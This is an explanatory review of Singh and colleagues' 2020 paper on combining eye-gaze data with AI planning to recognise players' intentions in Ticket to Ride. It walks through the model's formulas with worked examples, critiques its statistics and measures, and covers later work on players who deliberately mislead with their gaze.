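# "Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition" by Ronal Singh and colleagues

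## The problem the paper addresses

*Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition* is about how a computer can work out what a person is trying to do from their actions so far and where they look. Ronal Singh, Tim Miller, Joshua Newn, Eduardo Velloso, Frank Vetere and Liz Sonenberg wrote it at the University of Melbourne, and it appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in July 2020 (volume 284, article 103275). According to the abstract, in experiments with 40 people playing a board game, adding gaze to a method that used only actions improved accuracy by 22% and identified intentions correctly about 90 seconds earlier, without extra computation; when gaze was deceptive or only partly rational, the combined method was still 9% more accurate than either source alone.

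The same six people had proposed a simpler gaze model and tested it on 20 games in an earlier conference paper, *Combining Planning with Gaze for Online Human Intention Recognition* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2018). Much of the background below comes from that paper, which surveys the field at more length.

Intention recognition, which many researchers call "goal recognition", means inferring a person's goal or next actions from their behaviour. An online recogniser revises its estimate during the behaviour instead of waiting for a complete record, which makes it more useful for most practical purposes. Singh and colleagues give the examples of an assistant who hands a surgeon the next tool and a poker player who watches which cards an opponent looks at, where a correct answer is of little use once the other person has acted.

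### Actions and intentions

An ontic action changes the state of the world. Moving a chess piece is an ontic action, but staring at it is not, because the board stays the same. Recognisers that rely on ontic actions therefore get no information from a player who sits and thinks.

The vocabulary for intentions comes from the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, who distinguished three kinds in *The phenomenology of action* (2008). Distal intentions are a person's long-term goals, proximal intentions serve those goals in the near term, and motor intentions govern bodily movement. In an example from *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience*, becoming a doctor is a distal intention and joining the anatomy class is a proximal one. Singh and colleagues leave motor intentions aside. They count as an intention either a state of the world that the person wants to bring about or a single action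 that the person means to perform, so the same recogniser can try to predict both the next step and the goal behind it.

### Recognition by planning

Older recognisers used a plan library, a collection of known ways to reach each goal, and looked for the entry that best matched the observed actions. A library takes work to build, and it fails when someone reaches a familiar goal by an unfamiliar route. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) replaced the library with a planner, a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions with their costs, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal at a low total cost. They assumed that people pursuing a goal are more likely to follow efficient plans than wasteful ones. If the actions seen so far would be a wasteful way to start towards some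 goal, the person is probably not pursuing that goal.

In the simplest form of the method, the planner finds two plans for each candidate goal. One is the lowest-cost plan from the starting point, and the other is the lowest-cost plan that includes the actions already seen. The recogniser rates a goal as more likely when the difference between the two costs is smaller.

Suppose a woman leaves her office in a town laid out as a grid, where every block is the same length. The library is six blocks due north and the café is five blocks due east. An observer sees her walk two blocks north.

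| Goal | Cheapest plan | Cheapest plan that includes the two blocks north | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Café | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The café plan now takes nine blocks in total, counting the two she has already walked north, two back south, and five east. Her walk north was on the way to the library, so the library is the better guess, even though the café was nearer when she set out.

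To turn gaps into probabilities, Ramírez and Geffner use Bayes' rule:

P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

Here G is a goal, O is the sequence of observed actions, and α is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. P(G) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees any actions. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability of those actions if G is the goal, and it falls as the cost gap grows. A parameter β sets how steeply it falls, and so how strictly the observer expects people to be economical. With β at 1 and equal priors, a gap of 0 for the library and 4 for the café gives probabilities of about 97% and 3%.

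The original method differs from this sketch in one detail. Ramírez and Geffner compare the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions with the lowest-cost plan that does not, which need not be the lowest-cost plan overall. The café's numbers stay at 9 and 5, but the library's change because walking straight north is the only six-block route there, and any route that doesn't start that way is at least eight blocks long. The difference becomes 6 − 8 = −2, and the library's probability rises to about 98%. A walker taking the shortest route to the library has to start north, so the observation is especially likely if the library is the goal.

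All this planning takes a lot of computation. The original formulation calls the planner twice for every goal, and an online recogniser has to repeat both calls whenever it observes another action. Vered, Kaminka and Biham (2016), in *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring*, avoided half of this repetition. The optimal plan from the starting point does not depend on what the person does later, so their recogniser computes it only once per goal. After each observation, it plans only from the current position to the goal. With 10 goals and 20 observations, this reduces the number of planner calls from 400 to 210.

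They also replaced the difference in costs with a ratio, because they suspected that differences would mislead when the costs were large. In the example above, the library scores 6/6 = 1 and the café 5/9 ≈ 0.56, which gives probabilities of 64% and 36%. The ranking is the same as before but the confidence is very different, so the probabilities these methods produce depend a good deal on such choices.

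Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, then added two shortcuts. Their program skips replanning when a new observation still fits the leading goal, and it drops goals that the person seems to be moving away from. In the best case, it calls the planner only once per goal. However, it cannot restore a goal it dropped by mistake.

Masters and Sardina (2017) showed in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* that the simple gap in the table is nearly always enough for navigation problems. They proved that it equals the original cost difference except when every lowest-cost path to a goal contains the observed steps, as with the library. That exception never came up in their randomly generated test problems. On maps of connected rooms, the original calculation took 4 to 12 times as long as the simple one.

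They went on to prove that a recogniser can rank the goals using only the person's starting point and current location. The woman is now four blocks from the library, down from six, and seven from the café, up from five. These changes, −2 and +2, differ by 4, as do the gaps in the table, because the two blocks she has already walked add the same amount to both routes and cancel out. The proof applies to finding a path across a map, but not to planning in general.

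A few early actions often fit many goals, and none of these savings helps with that. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's test problems, lettered blocks are stacked to spell one of 20 words. When their recogniser was given only 10% of the actions, an average of six words tied for first place, always including the true one. With half of the actions, the average fell to about two. A better planner would not have broken these ties, because the observed moves were equally good openings for several words. Other knowledge could be added through the prior, but Ramírez and Geffner gave every goal the same prior in their experiments, as did Masters and Sardina. Singh and colleagues use gaze to set the prior.

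### Gaze as evidence

Many times a second, an eye tracker records where a person is looking. Software then divides the recording into fixations, during which the eyes rest on one target, and saccades, the quick jumps in between. Researchers choose the minimum duration of a fixation; Singh and colleagues used 60 milliseconds in 2018.

Singh and colleagues treat gaze as a clue to what people will do next because people rarely act on something without looking at it first, and have less reason to look at places where they have already done what they came to do. Studies of everyday tasks support at least the first observation. *The Statistics of Eye Movements and Binocular Disparities during VR Gaming* describes a study of people making tea, in which nearly all fixations landed on the object in their hands or on one they would soon pick up.

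Later work suggests that people can look at an object long before they use it. In *Look-ahead fixations during visuomotor behavior*, Sullivan, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) recorded people assembling a camping tent and identified the fixations that related to future steps. Of these, 35% came within 10 seconds before the person handled the object and 75% within 100 seconds. These percentages cover only fixations already identified as forward-looking, so they don't show which fixations a recogniser should rely on while the person is still working.

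Before 2018, most attempts to predict intentions from gaze used machine learning. A good example is *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration* (Huang, Andrist and colleagues, 2015), which tested whether a customer's gaze revealed the next sandwich ingredient they wanted before they named it. Thirteen pairs of volunteers, all wearing eye-tracking glasses, sat across a table from each other with 23 ingredients between them. One person played the customer and asked for 15 ingredients, one at a time and without pointing, while the other played the worker and added each to the sandwich. Then they swapped roles.

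A very crude rule did well. Guessing whichever ingredient the customer had looked at last was right 65% of the time, where random guessing would have managed between 4% and 11%. Huang and colleagues then trained a support vector machine, a standard program for sorting examples into classes, on four features of the gaze record: how many times the customer glanced at an ingredient, how long the first glance lasted, how long all the glances lasted together, and whether the ingredient was the last one looked at. The total time proved the most informative. The trained predictor reached 76%, and its correct answers came about 1.8 seconds before the customer spoke. (Singh and colleagues put its real-time accuracy at 83% when they describe the study, but 76% is the figure that Huang and colleagues report.)

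In 23 of the 62 episodes that the predictor got wrong, the recording showed no glance at the requested ingredient. Huang and colleagues suggest that some customers had already decided during an earlier request, though in other cases the tracker may have missed the glance. In either case, a predictor that uses only gaze and starts afresh with each request cannot make up for the missing glance.

Singh and colleagues (2020) object to learned predictors of this kind for three reasons. The models need training data, which the group did not have for many of the applications it cared about. They are also opaque, so it is hard to explain why they produced one prediction rather than another. Finally, researchers had mostly tested them on single intentions, usually proximal ones.

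The complaint about data needs qualifying, since Huang and colleagues trained and tested their predictor on only 276 episodes. The bigger difficulty is that all of them came from one task. Huang and colleagues caution that their results depend on the setting and the data, and nobody could know how well a predictor tuned on sandwich orders would do elsewhere without recording people again. A planner needs no recordings, but somebody has to describe the new task's actions and costs. It also produces a plan that a person can inspect, although Singh and colleagues claim only that this gives "better chances" of explaining the result. The point about short-term prediction seems the strongest, because a warning of 1.8 seconds may be enough for a robot handing over a sandwich ingredient but is of little use to anyone who wants to know where a person's plan will lead in several minutes.

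Planning methods can reason about distant goals, but they ignore gaze, so they have no evidence before the first ontic action. Earlier work by Newn and several of the same colleagues suggested that gaze could supply this evidence. They showed human observers a visualization of where a player was looking during a strategy game, and the observers could sometimes infer the player's plans before the player had made a move.

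### Ticket to Ride

That game was Ticket to Ride, which Singh and colleagues also used in their experiments. Players compete to claim train routes between neighbouring cities on a map of North America. Each player holds secret ticket cards that name pairs of cities, such as Dallas and New York, and gains points for connecting a pair or loses the same number for failing to. Only one player can claim each route, so a player who guesses an opponent's ticket can claim a route the opponent needs.

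In the terms above, completing a ticket is a distal intention, claiming a particular route is a proximal one, and the claim itself is an ontic action. The 2018 and 2020 papers share an example on this map. A player starting from Santa Fe has taken the route north to Denver and is heading for an unknown city. Oklahoma is now an unlikely destination, because a sensible player would have gone there directly. But Seattle, Calgary and Winnipeg are all equally far from Denver in the example, so a recogniser that uses only the claimed route has to rate them as equally likely. If the player has also been looking at the route between Helena and Seattle, Seattle becomes a better guess than the other two.

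## How the model combines gaze with plans

In the Santa Fe example, the player's gaze made Seattle the best guess. Singh and colleagues say Calgary should still rank above Oklahoma, because Calgary fits the claimed route to Denver, while Oklahoma fits neither that route nor the player's gaze. To produce such a ranking, they calculate one number from gaze and another from the claimed routes for every possible intention, and multiply the two.

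Singh and colleagues published the formulas in 2018. In *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, Le, Singh and Miller (2021) restate the gaze score and the rule for combining it with actions, and credit the model to both the 2018 and 2020 papers.

### From looks to a gaze prior

The 2018 program divides the game screen into target areas and links each one to something the player might do. Looking at a route may mean that the player wants to claim it, and looking at a card may mean that the player wants to pick it up. A fixation starts when the player's gaze settles on a target area and ends when it moves to another, and it counts only if it meets the 60-millisecond minimum. (This is closer to a visit than to a fixation in the strict sense, since the eyes can move around within the area.) If a blink interrupts a visit for less than 60 milliseconds, the program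 joins the two halves. For each area it keeps the total time and the number of fixations, and turns them into a score:

score(i) = log(λ × total fixation time + (1 − λ) × fixation count)

Here i is an intention, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much time matters relative to the count. Singh and colleagues set λ to 0.8. Times in milliseconds soon reach the thousands and would outweigh the counts, so the model multiplies each count by the threshold, which adds 60 milliseconds for every look before weighting. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the gaze prior, P(i | gaze).

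Singh and colleagues added the logarithm because people change their minds. If the score grew in proportion to viewing time, a route that a player had studied early in the game would stay far ahead of one that had just caught the player's interest. With a logarithm, old looks keep their value, but each further second adds less. If we ignore the counts, a route with one second of gaze scores about three-quarters as much as a route with ten. The researchers decided against discounting old looks because a player who has settled on a plan may stop looking at its routes, and discounting would then erase intentions the player still holds.

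An invented example shows how strong this effect is. A player has looked at three routes, each representing a possible intention. The weighted total for route A is 0.8 × 3,000 + 0.2 × 10 × 60 = 2,520.

| Route | Gaze time | Looks | Weighted total | Logarithm | Gaze prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 ms | 10 | 2,520 | 7.83 | 0.42 |
| B | 600 ms | 3 | 516 | 6.25 | 0.33 |
| C | 120 ms | 1 | 108 | 4.68 | 0.25 |

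The player looked at A for 25 times as long as at C, but the logarithm makes A's prior only 1.7 times as large. A single, possibly accidental glance of 120 milliseconds gives C a quarter of the probability. Without the logarithm, the priors would be 0.80, 0.16 and 0.03.

The amount of flattening also depends on the unit of time, which is awkward for a probability. If the program measured time in multiples of the 60-millisecond threshold instead of milliseconds, time and count would still be on the same scale, but the priors would become 0.58, 0.33 and 0.09. The routes would stay in the same order, but the gaps between their priors matter because the next step multiplies the priors by evidence from actions.

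### The combination rule

The model's central formula is

P(i | actions, gaze) ∝ P(actions | i) × P(i | gaze)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the likelihood from planning-based recognition, and the second is the gaze prior. It is a "prior" only in the sense that it comes before the actions in the calculation. The program keeps revising it throughout the game as the player looks around.

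The derivation takes four steps. Singh and colleagues write them with equals signs but leave out constants that are the same for every intention, since these cannot affect the ranking.

1. By Bayes' rule, P(i | actions, gaze) ∝ P(actions, gaze | i) × P(i).
2. The joint probability splits into two factors: P(actions, gaze | i) = P(gaze | i) × P(actions | gaze, i).
3. The authors assume that gaze adds nothing about the actions once the intention is known, so P(actions | gaze, i) becomes P(actions | i).
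4. By Bayes' rule again, P(gaze | i) × P(i) ∝ P(i | gaze), which leaves the formula above.

The fourth step would be exact if the gaze prior were a true probability, but the prior is a normalised score that Singh and colleagues designed by hand. The prior also includes P(i), so the formula has no separate term for other background knowledge, such as which tickets players tend to choose.

The third step matters most. Singh and colleagues defend it by discarding looks at a route once the player has claimed it, so that a look and the claim that follows it don't both count as evidence. They then say that the actions do not depend on gaze, although past actions do influence where people look. But conditional independence is symmetric, so if gaze gives no information about the actions once we know the intention, the actions give none about gaze either. The assumption fails when a player stops looking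 at a route after claiming it but still pursues the same ticket.

Discarding old looks only partly prevents double counting. Suppose a player must connect Dallas and New York and can choose between two equally good paths, one to the north and one to the south. Even an observer who knew the player's ticket would learn something from their gaze, because someone who keeps looking at the southern routes will probably claim southern routes. After the first southern claim, the program drops the looks at that route but keeps the looks at the rest of the southern path. The claim and the remaining looks reflect the same choice of path, but the formula counts them as separate evidence. As a result, it is likely to give too much weight to the intentions that the southern path serves.

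Research on hand movements also suggests that gaze and action stay connected when the goal is fixed. In the review *Gaze-based intention estimation*, Belardinelli (2023) reports that the eyes usually reach an object 0.5 to 1 second before the hand does, and that the grasp a person intends to use affects where on the object they look. Two people who want the same cup may therefore look at different parts of it if they plan to pick it up differently. Singh and colleagues leave these motor details out of their model, so the finding doesn't show how much the assumption hurts the model's predictions in a board game.

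Engineers still make the same assumption that gaze and action are independent given the target. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps a person steer a robot arm towards one of several objects. It relies on the assumption when it multiplies a probability from the person's gaze by a probability from the arm's motion. With 20 participants, it cut the time to retrieve an object by at least 61% compared with two methods that relied on distance to the target. Because neither of those methods used gaze, the result shows that a system can work well with the assumption, but not that the assumption is true.

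The alternative is to model gaze and actions together. In *SAGE*, Kuang and Agarwal (2026) argue that most existing systems miss how the two depend on each other, and they trained one neural network to recognise and predict both from video. The training set for just one of their three datasets, which shows people cooking, contained 25,650 clips. Even their network predicts future actions from future gaze without also using past gaze. Adding past gaze made the predictions slightly worse, so some of the dependence may not be worth modelling.

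Singh and colleagues say that keeping the two parts separate also reduces computation, because gaze data arrives constantly and the program can update the prior without running the planner again. To reduce computation further on large problems, they suggest running the planner only on the intentions that gaze already makes fairly likely. In the game they did something similar and kept only the routes that the player had looked at. This rule is much stricter than assigning a low prior, because later evidence cannot bring back a route that the eye tracker missed.

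### Scoring the plans

The second number measures how well each intention fits the routes that the player has already claimed. In its general form, the 2018 formula is

P(actions | i) = κ × min costdiff(πᵢ, πᵢ°)

Here πᵢ is the best plan for intention i that includes the observed actions, πᵢ° is an optimal plan that need not include them, and κ is a constant that scales the results into probabilities. An intention can have several optimal plans, and "min" picks the one that gives the smallest costdiff. Singh and colleagues leave the definition of costdiff open so that it can suit the task.

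For Ticket to Ride, Singh and colleagues generated the plans with Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path through a network. The planner produced four plans for each ticket, two that included the claimed routes and two that did not. Each pair contained one plan for the shortest connection and one for the connection that took the fewest moves, including moves spent picking up cards. They then defined costdiff as the number of routes that two plans have in common.

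They chose this measure because players can claim the routes of a path in any order. Someone connecting Dallas to New York might start at both ends and fill in the middle later. Such a player has no single current position, so a recogniser can't simply measure the remaining distance, as it can for a person walking to a destination.

The name "costdiff" is misleading, however, because a count of shared routes measures similarity. A higher count means that the player's claims fit the intention better, so it makes sense for the probability to rise with it. But Singh and colleagues say that they want to compare a plan with the *closest* optimal plan, and taking the minimum count finds the optimal plan that is *least* like the player's. The minimum would find the closest plan if costdiff were a true difference in cost, but then the probability should fall as costdiff grows. If a ticket had two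 equally short paths with no routes in common, and a player had followed one of them perfectly, the minimum count would be zero and the formula would rule out the correct ticket. Using the maximum would fix this. Singh and colleagues do not say how their program chose among the plans it generated, so the published formula may not match what they ran.

The count can also favor a ticket just because it needs more routes. The formula includes shared routes that nobody has claimed yet, although Singh and colleagues explain it as a way to reward paths on which the player has already claimed many routes. Before the first claim, the best plan that includes the player's actions is just an optimal plan, so every route in it counts as shared. A ticket that needs six routes would then score three times as high as one that needs two.

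Le and colleagues avoid both difficulties in their later work by going back to a likelihood that falls as the cost gap grows, 1/e^costdiff.

Singh and colleagues simplified the game in several ways to make the planning manageable:

- They assumed that the player always holds wild cards. Players pay for routes with coloured cards that the opponent cannot see, and a wild card can stand in for any colour. With unlimited wild cards, the program never has to guess what the player can afford, and planning becomes a matter of finding paths.
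- They left out blocking, in which a player claims a route just to obstruct the opponent, and the bonus for the longest continuous route. By their own account, these are the most common aims in the game apart from completing tickets.
- They assumed that players do not bluff, either by claiming routes they don't need or by looking at places that don't interest them.

Blocking seems to be the most serious omission for a model that uses gaze. A player trying to block an opponent has good reason to study the routes the opponent needs, and the program would treat those looks as evidence of which ticket the player holds.

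In the invented example, suppose that the plan for A shares one route with an optimal plan, and the plans for B and C share two each. A has the highest gaze prior, but B and C would be tied if the model used only the claimed routes, as Seattle and Calgary were.

| Route | Gaze prior | Shared routes | Product | Final probability | Final probability without the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
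| A | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.33 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

B ranks first because it does reasonably well on both gaze and plans, but without the logarithm A would be the clear favourite. With the logarithm, B's one extra shared route counts for so much that A would need more than five minutes of gaze to match B, which has 0.6 seconds. Whether that balance is sensible depends on how much one trusts the plan score. The formulas give no way to adjust the balance, since changing λ only shifts the weight between two ways of measuring gaze.

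### What changed in 2020

The 2018 model assigned each look to a single target area, but people also see what surrounds the point they look at. According to Le and colleagues, sharp vision covers about 2 degrees of the visual field, and less detailed vision extends well beyond that. On a screen 60 centimetres away, 2 degrees is a circle about 2 centimetres across. A player whose gaze rests on Chicago may be considering any of the routes that meet there, including some that the 2018 model would have recorded as never looked at.

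*Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition* therefore introduced a foveal vision function, named after the fovea, the small part of the retina that provides sharp sight. Le and colleagues describe the function as highest at the gaze point and falling with distance, so a nearby target can receive partial credit. The 2020 paper illustrates this with two circles around Chicago that mark the areas outside central vision.

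Le and colleagues report that the threshold for a fixation also rose, from 60 to 200 milliseconds. They put the average human fixation at around 300 milliseconds, so the original threshold counted some very brief glances. In the invented example, C's only look lasted 120 milliseconds and would no longer count, so C would depend on whatever partial credit it received from looks at its neighbours.

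The 2020 paper also extended the model to distal intentions, the players' long-term goals. The 2018 definitions already covered them, but the authors had measured success by how well the program predicted individual routes. In 2020 they also tested whether it could recognise the long-term goals. These are harder to recognise from gaze because a ticket has no single place on the map. A player looking at one route may need it for any of several tickets, and only the plans can connect that route to the cities at either end of a ticket.

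### Why it needs no training data

The 2018 model requires only a fixation threshold, a value for λ and a list of what each target area might mean, in addition to the game description that any planner needs. Its designers can specify all of this before anyone plays. Le and colleagues call the link between gaze and intentions "straightforward to define". That is true of a board game, where every route has its own place on the screen, but the link would be harder to define in a kitchen, where one knife can serve many purposes.

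Singh and colleagues set λ to 0.8 by hand, explaining only that they preferred fixation length to fixation count. Crocher, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested different values in *Towards a Gaze-Informed Movement Intention Model for Robot-Assisted Upper-Limb Rehabilitation*, where they used the gaze score to predict which of three targets on a screen a person was about to reach for. As they varied λ, accuracy ranged from 58.3% to 73.3% when people had to find a particular target and from 50.8% to 62.5% when they could choose freely. Accuracy was slightly lower when the score used only time or only counts, but the differences were not statistically significant, and with six participants the study could easily have missed a real effect. The study also doesn't show whether the logarithm matters. Crocher and colleagues left it out, but they always predicted the target with the highest score, and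 taking logarithms never changes which score is highest. The logarithm makes a difference only when the score is combined with a second source of evidence, as it is in the combined model.

The calculation is short enough that a person can trace any prediction back to its causes. In the example, the program ranks B above A because B's plan shares two routes with an optimal plan and A's shares only one, which outweighs A's longer viewing time. A person can verify this by looking up the gaze times, checking the plans on the map and redoing the multiplication. They can also find out why a prediction failed. For example, if a player stared at a route only because the opponent seemed to want it, that route will have a high gaze prior even though the player never needed it for their own plans.

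## The board-game experiments and their results

To test the model, Singh and colleagues needed recordings of people pursuing secret, long-term plans in small steps, so they recorded 20 pairs playing a digital version of Ticket to Ride in a university laboratory.

### How the researchers recorded the games

The two players sat in separate rooms, as if they were playing online, and an eye tracker on each monitor recorded where they looked 90 times a second. After a tutorial, each pair played an ordinary game to get used to the rules. In the second game, one player, the "aware" player, saw a live picture of where the opponent was looking, laid over the game board. The opponent, the "naive" player, knew that the laboratory was tracking their gaze but not that the other player could see it.

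The picture was a heatmap, whose colours show where a person's gaze has rested most. *Evaluating Real-Time Gaze Representations to Infer Intentions in Competitive Turn-Based Strategy Games* (Newn, Velloso and colleagues, 2017) compared nine ways of displaying a player's gaze to spectators. The heatmap revealed the player's intentions best, and the spectators liked it most. The 2017 version covered the last two seconds of gaze, long enough to show several points of interest without hiding the board.

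Singh and colleagues used the heatmap to imitate a computer opponent that reacts to where a player looks. This probably made the naive players harder to predict, since an opponent who can guess a player's plans can also block them.

The arrangement produced two kinds of gaze. Naive players had little reason to control their eyes, so the researchers treat their gaze as natural. Aware players could see how much a heatmap reveals about a player's intentions. Newn, Allison and colleagues (2018), in *Looks can be deceiving*, found that players who know about the tracking manipulate their gaze to hide their intentions, with varying success. Le and colleagues write that the aware players knew their opponents could see their gaze too, whereas Singh and colleagues describe a display that worked in only one direction. Under either account, "deceptive gaze" describes what the aware players did as a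 group, and some of them may have deceived much less than others. They probably also followed the moving heatmap with their eyes to routes they didn't need, which may have made their gaze unusual even when they weren't trying to deceive.

The 2018 and 2020 papers almost certainly analyse the same sessions, which would make the 2020 experiment a further analysis rather than a repetition with new people. The 2018 paper covers the 20 naive players and mentions the aware players as a subject for future work, and the 2020 paper covers 40 players. Le and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote both papers, say that the 2020 data came from 20 pairs and that Newn's group had used it in *Looks can be deceiving*. The descriptions also give the same average game length, 21 minutes.

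The players were 22 women and 18 men from one university, aged 18 to 39, with an average age of 23. After the sessions, the researchers recorded by hand which routes each player had claimed. The program then made its predictions from these records and the gaze logs. This is a fair way to test an online recogniser, as long as each prediction uses only data up to that point in the game. But a system that plays or advises during a real game would also have to detect the claimed routes automatically.

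### What counted as a correct prediction

The 2018 experiment compared two versions of the program. The combined model used gaze and claimed routes, while the actions-only model was the same program with gaze switched off. Each version ranked the possible intentions, of which there were 79, and the researchers examined the ten routes at the top of the list. They used three main measures:

- Precision is the share of the listed routes that were correct.
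- Recall is the share of the routes the player claimed that the program had predicted.
- The inference horizon is the number of seconds between a correct prediction and the move it predicted.

If the program lists ten routes and the player claims seven of them plus seven unlisted routes, precision is 70% and recall is 50%.

Singh and colleagues allowed the program ten guesses because a player usually has several routes in mind at once, and the cards in their hand limit which one they can claim next. They aimed to predict the player's next several moves rather than the next one. They also scored the program with five guesses and with one.

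### Results for the naive players

| Guesses | Precision with gaze | Precision without gaze | Recall with gaze | Recall without gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 47% | 50% | 34% |
| 5 | 63% | 35% | 44% | 24% |
| 1 | 55% | 23% | 37% | 16% |

The "accuracy" that Singh and colleagues report, 71% with gaze and 47% without it, is precision when the program had ten guesses. Gaze helped most when the program had only one guess, more than doubling precision.

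However, the reported precision and recall don't fit their definitions. If a program ranks its guesses well, its first guess should be the most reliable, so precision should fall as the list gets longer, but here it rises. Precision is also roughly 1.4 to 1.5 times recall in every row, with or without gaze. Precision divides the number of correct predictions by the number of routes listed, and recall divides the same number by the number of routes claimed, so cutting the list from ten routes to one should have changed that ratio drastically.

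Both columns behave more like hit rates, which record how often a route the player claimed had been on the list. A hit rate rises with the number of guesses because a longer list is more likely to include any given route. The comparison between the two models still holds if the researchers scored both the same way, but it would be unwise to conclude from the 71% that seven of every ten listed routes were right.

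The team also described the experiment in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. Using the single-guess figures, they wrote that the basic model had correctly predicted the "next move" 23% of the time and that gaze had raised this to 55%. This overstates the paper's result, because the model was predicting routes that a player might not claim until several moves later.

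The inference horizon in the 2018 paper concerns individual moves, although the article also describes the gain in time as a gain in predicting the player's destination city. Correct predictions came an average of 327 seconds before the move with gaze and 233 seconds before it without, a difference of 94 seconds. Both averages are far larger than the 1.8 seconds in the sandwich experiment, partly because players often need several turns to collect the cards for a route, so even a lucky guess can come minutes early. The combined model also predicted more routes correctly, so the two averages may cover different sets of moves, and the 94 seconds is not necessarily the time saved on any one route.

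Adding gaze data did not slow the program down. The program took an average of 76 milliseconds to produce its list with gaze and 79 without, and the difference was not statistically significant. Skipping the routes that a player had never looked at probably made up for the time needed to score the gaze.

Singh and colleagues say they compared the models with Welch's t-test, which is for two separate groups. The statistics they report seem to come from a paired test, which looks at the difference between the models within each game:

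- They report 19 degrees of freedom for both precision and the inference horizon. A paired test on 20 games has exactly 19, while Welch's test on the horizon figures would have about 36.
- Their effect sizes, 1.14 for precision and 0.74 for the horizon, are what one gets by dividing the reported t-values, 5.09 and 3.31, by the square root of 20. This is the usual calculation for paired data.

A paired test is better here because both models made predictions about the same games, and some games are harder to predict than others. The mistake is probably only in the name of the test, but it affects how strong the evidence looks. With the reported averages and standard deviations, a Welch's test on the inference horizon would give a p-value of about 0.03, instead of the reported value below 0.01.

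The results for individual games mostly match the averages. The combined model was more accurate in 16 of the 20 games, equally accurate in three and less accurate in one. It also predicted moves earlier in 17 games.

### Where gaze made predictions worse

Gaze reduced accuracy only in game 2, where the players kept trying to block each other. When an opponent takes a route that a player needs, the player has to find another way or give up the ticket. Singh and colleagues found that intentions changed quickly in this game and that players tended to act on a new plan almost at once. The gaze data became noise, and the model that used only actions did slightly better.

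The design of the gaze score explains this failure. The score never discounts old looks, so after a block, a player's looks at the old plan still count in its favour, while the new plan has almost none. If the player acts within seconds, there is no time for the new plan to gather as many. The program also wrongly counts a would-be blocker's looks as interest in a ticket.

The actions-only model also predicted moves earlier in games 1 and 3, which the researchers again attribute to blocking and rapid changes of mind. They noticed these patterns when they reviewed the games afterward, and they acknowledge that the exceptions could be statistical anomalies. It is hard to tell from so few exceptions. A direct test would compare the models before and after each block across all 20 games.

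Singh and colleagues leave open for future work whether a program could detect when gaze has become too noisy, and then filter out old inferences or ignore gaze altogether. Simply discarding old gaze data sooner would help after a block, but in games with fewer blocks it could make the program drop plans that the player still holds.

### Results with deceptive gaze

In *Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition*, the group tested the improved gaze model on both kinds of player. They also added a gaze-only model, which the 2018 experiment lacked. That experiment showed that gaze helps a planner, but a program that ignored the claimed routes and ranked everything by gaze might have done just as well as the combination.

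| Players' gaze | Compared with | Result for the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Actions-only model | 22% more accurate, and about 90 seconds earlier |
| Deceptive or semi-rational | Actions-only and gaze-only models | 9% more accurate |

"Semi-rational" gaze includes looks unrelated to the task. The group reports that all these differences were significant at the 5% level, and that the combined model beat the other two at recognising both individual routes and long-term goals.

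The abstract does not specify whether its percentages are percentage points or relative improvements. If the actions-only model scored 47%, as it did in 2018, a gain of 22 percentage points would bring the combined model to 69%, but a relative gain of 22% would bring it only to 57%. The abstract also gives a single figure of 9% for the comparison with two different models.

The gain of about 90 seconds is close to the 94 seconds from 2018, but both figures come from the same 20 games, so the new one adds little independent support. The new model may also suit these games particularly well, because the researchers revised it after seeing how the old one performed on the naive players' games. Only tests with new players could show whether the improvements carry over.

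The result for deceptive gaze is more surprising. The combined model still works with deceptive players partly because it multiplies the gaze score by the plan score. Staring at a decoy raises its gaze score, but its plan score stays low unless the player also spends turns and cards claiming routes that fit it. This limits the effect of deception, but it doesn't explain why the combined model did better than the actions-only model, which ignores gaze. The aware players' gaze must have contained some true information about their plans, since it is difficult to plan a path across a crowded map without looking at it. Le and colleagues report that Newn's group had already concluded that these players could not entirely avoid revealing their plans.

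The drop from 22% to 9% does not isolate the effect of deception on the model. The two figures have different baselines and come from different people, and the heatmap may also have distracted the aware players.

The team had already written in The Conversation that players' deceptive strategies "do not fool AIs as well as they fool humans". The 2020 comparison supports part of this claim, since the program still benefited from gaze that people had tried to disguise. But it only compared three versions of a program, and testing the claim about humans would require people and the program to watch the same deceptive players.

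All of these results come from a single game that suits the method well. Every route has its own place on the screen, the goals are pairs of cities, and players have to search the map repeatedly. The players had just finished a tutorial and one practice game. People who know the map by heart may look at it less, and they may also block more cleverly, which the planner doesn't model. The planner also assumes unlimited wild cards, so it can't use the cards a player picks up as a clue to the next route. A better planner would improve the actions-only model, and gaze might then add less.

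## Later tests, uses and citations

Le and colleagues, from the same Melbourne group, ran the closest later test of the combined gaze and planning model. They tried it on a new navigation game and on the Ticket to Ride recordings, and compared it with their own deception-adjusted model, which gives less weight to suspicious gaze.

### How people mislead with their eyes

*Looks can be deceiving*, by Newn and colleagues, sorts the tricks of players who knew about the gaze tracking into eight strategies. Players could avert their gaze (avoid looking at the places they wanted), scatter, misdirect or camouflage it, or use decoys. The other three strategies are obstruction, risk reduction and information reduction. Players both hid the truth and displayed something false, which theorists of deception treat as distinct.

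Le and colleagues saw three strategies in their own game. Some players scattered their gaze over the whole screen or over every possible destination. Others looked near the true destination and relied on brief glances or peripheral vision to find it. A third group stared at a false destination.

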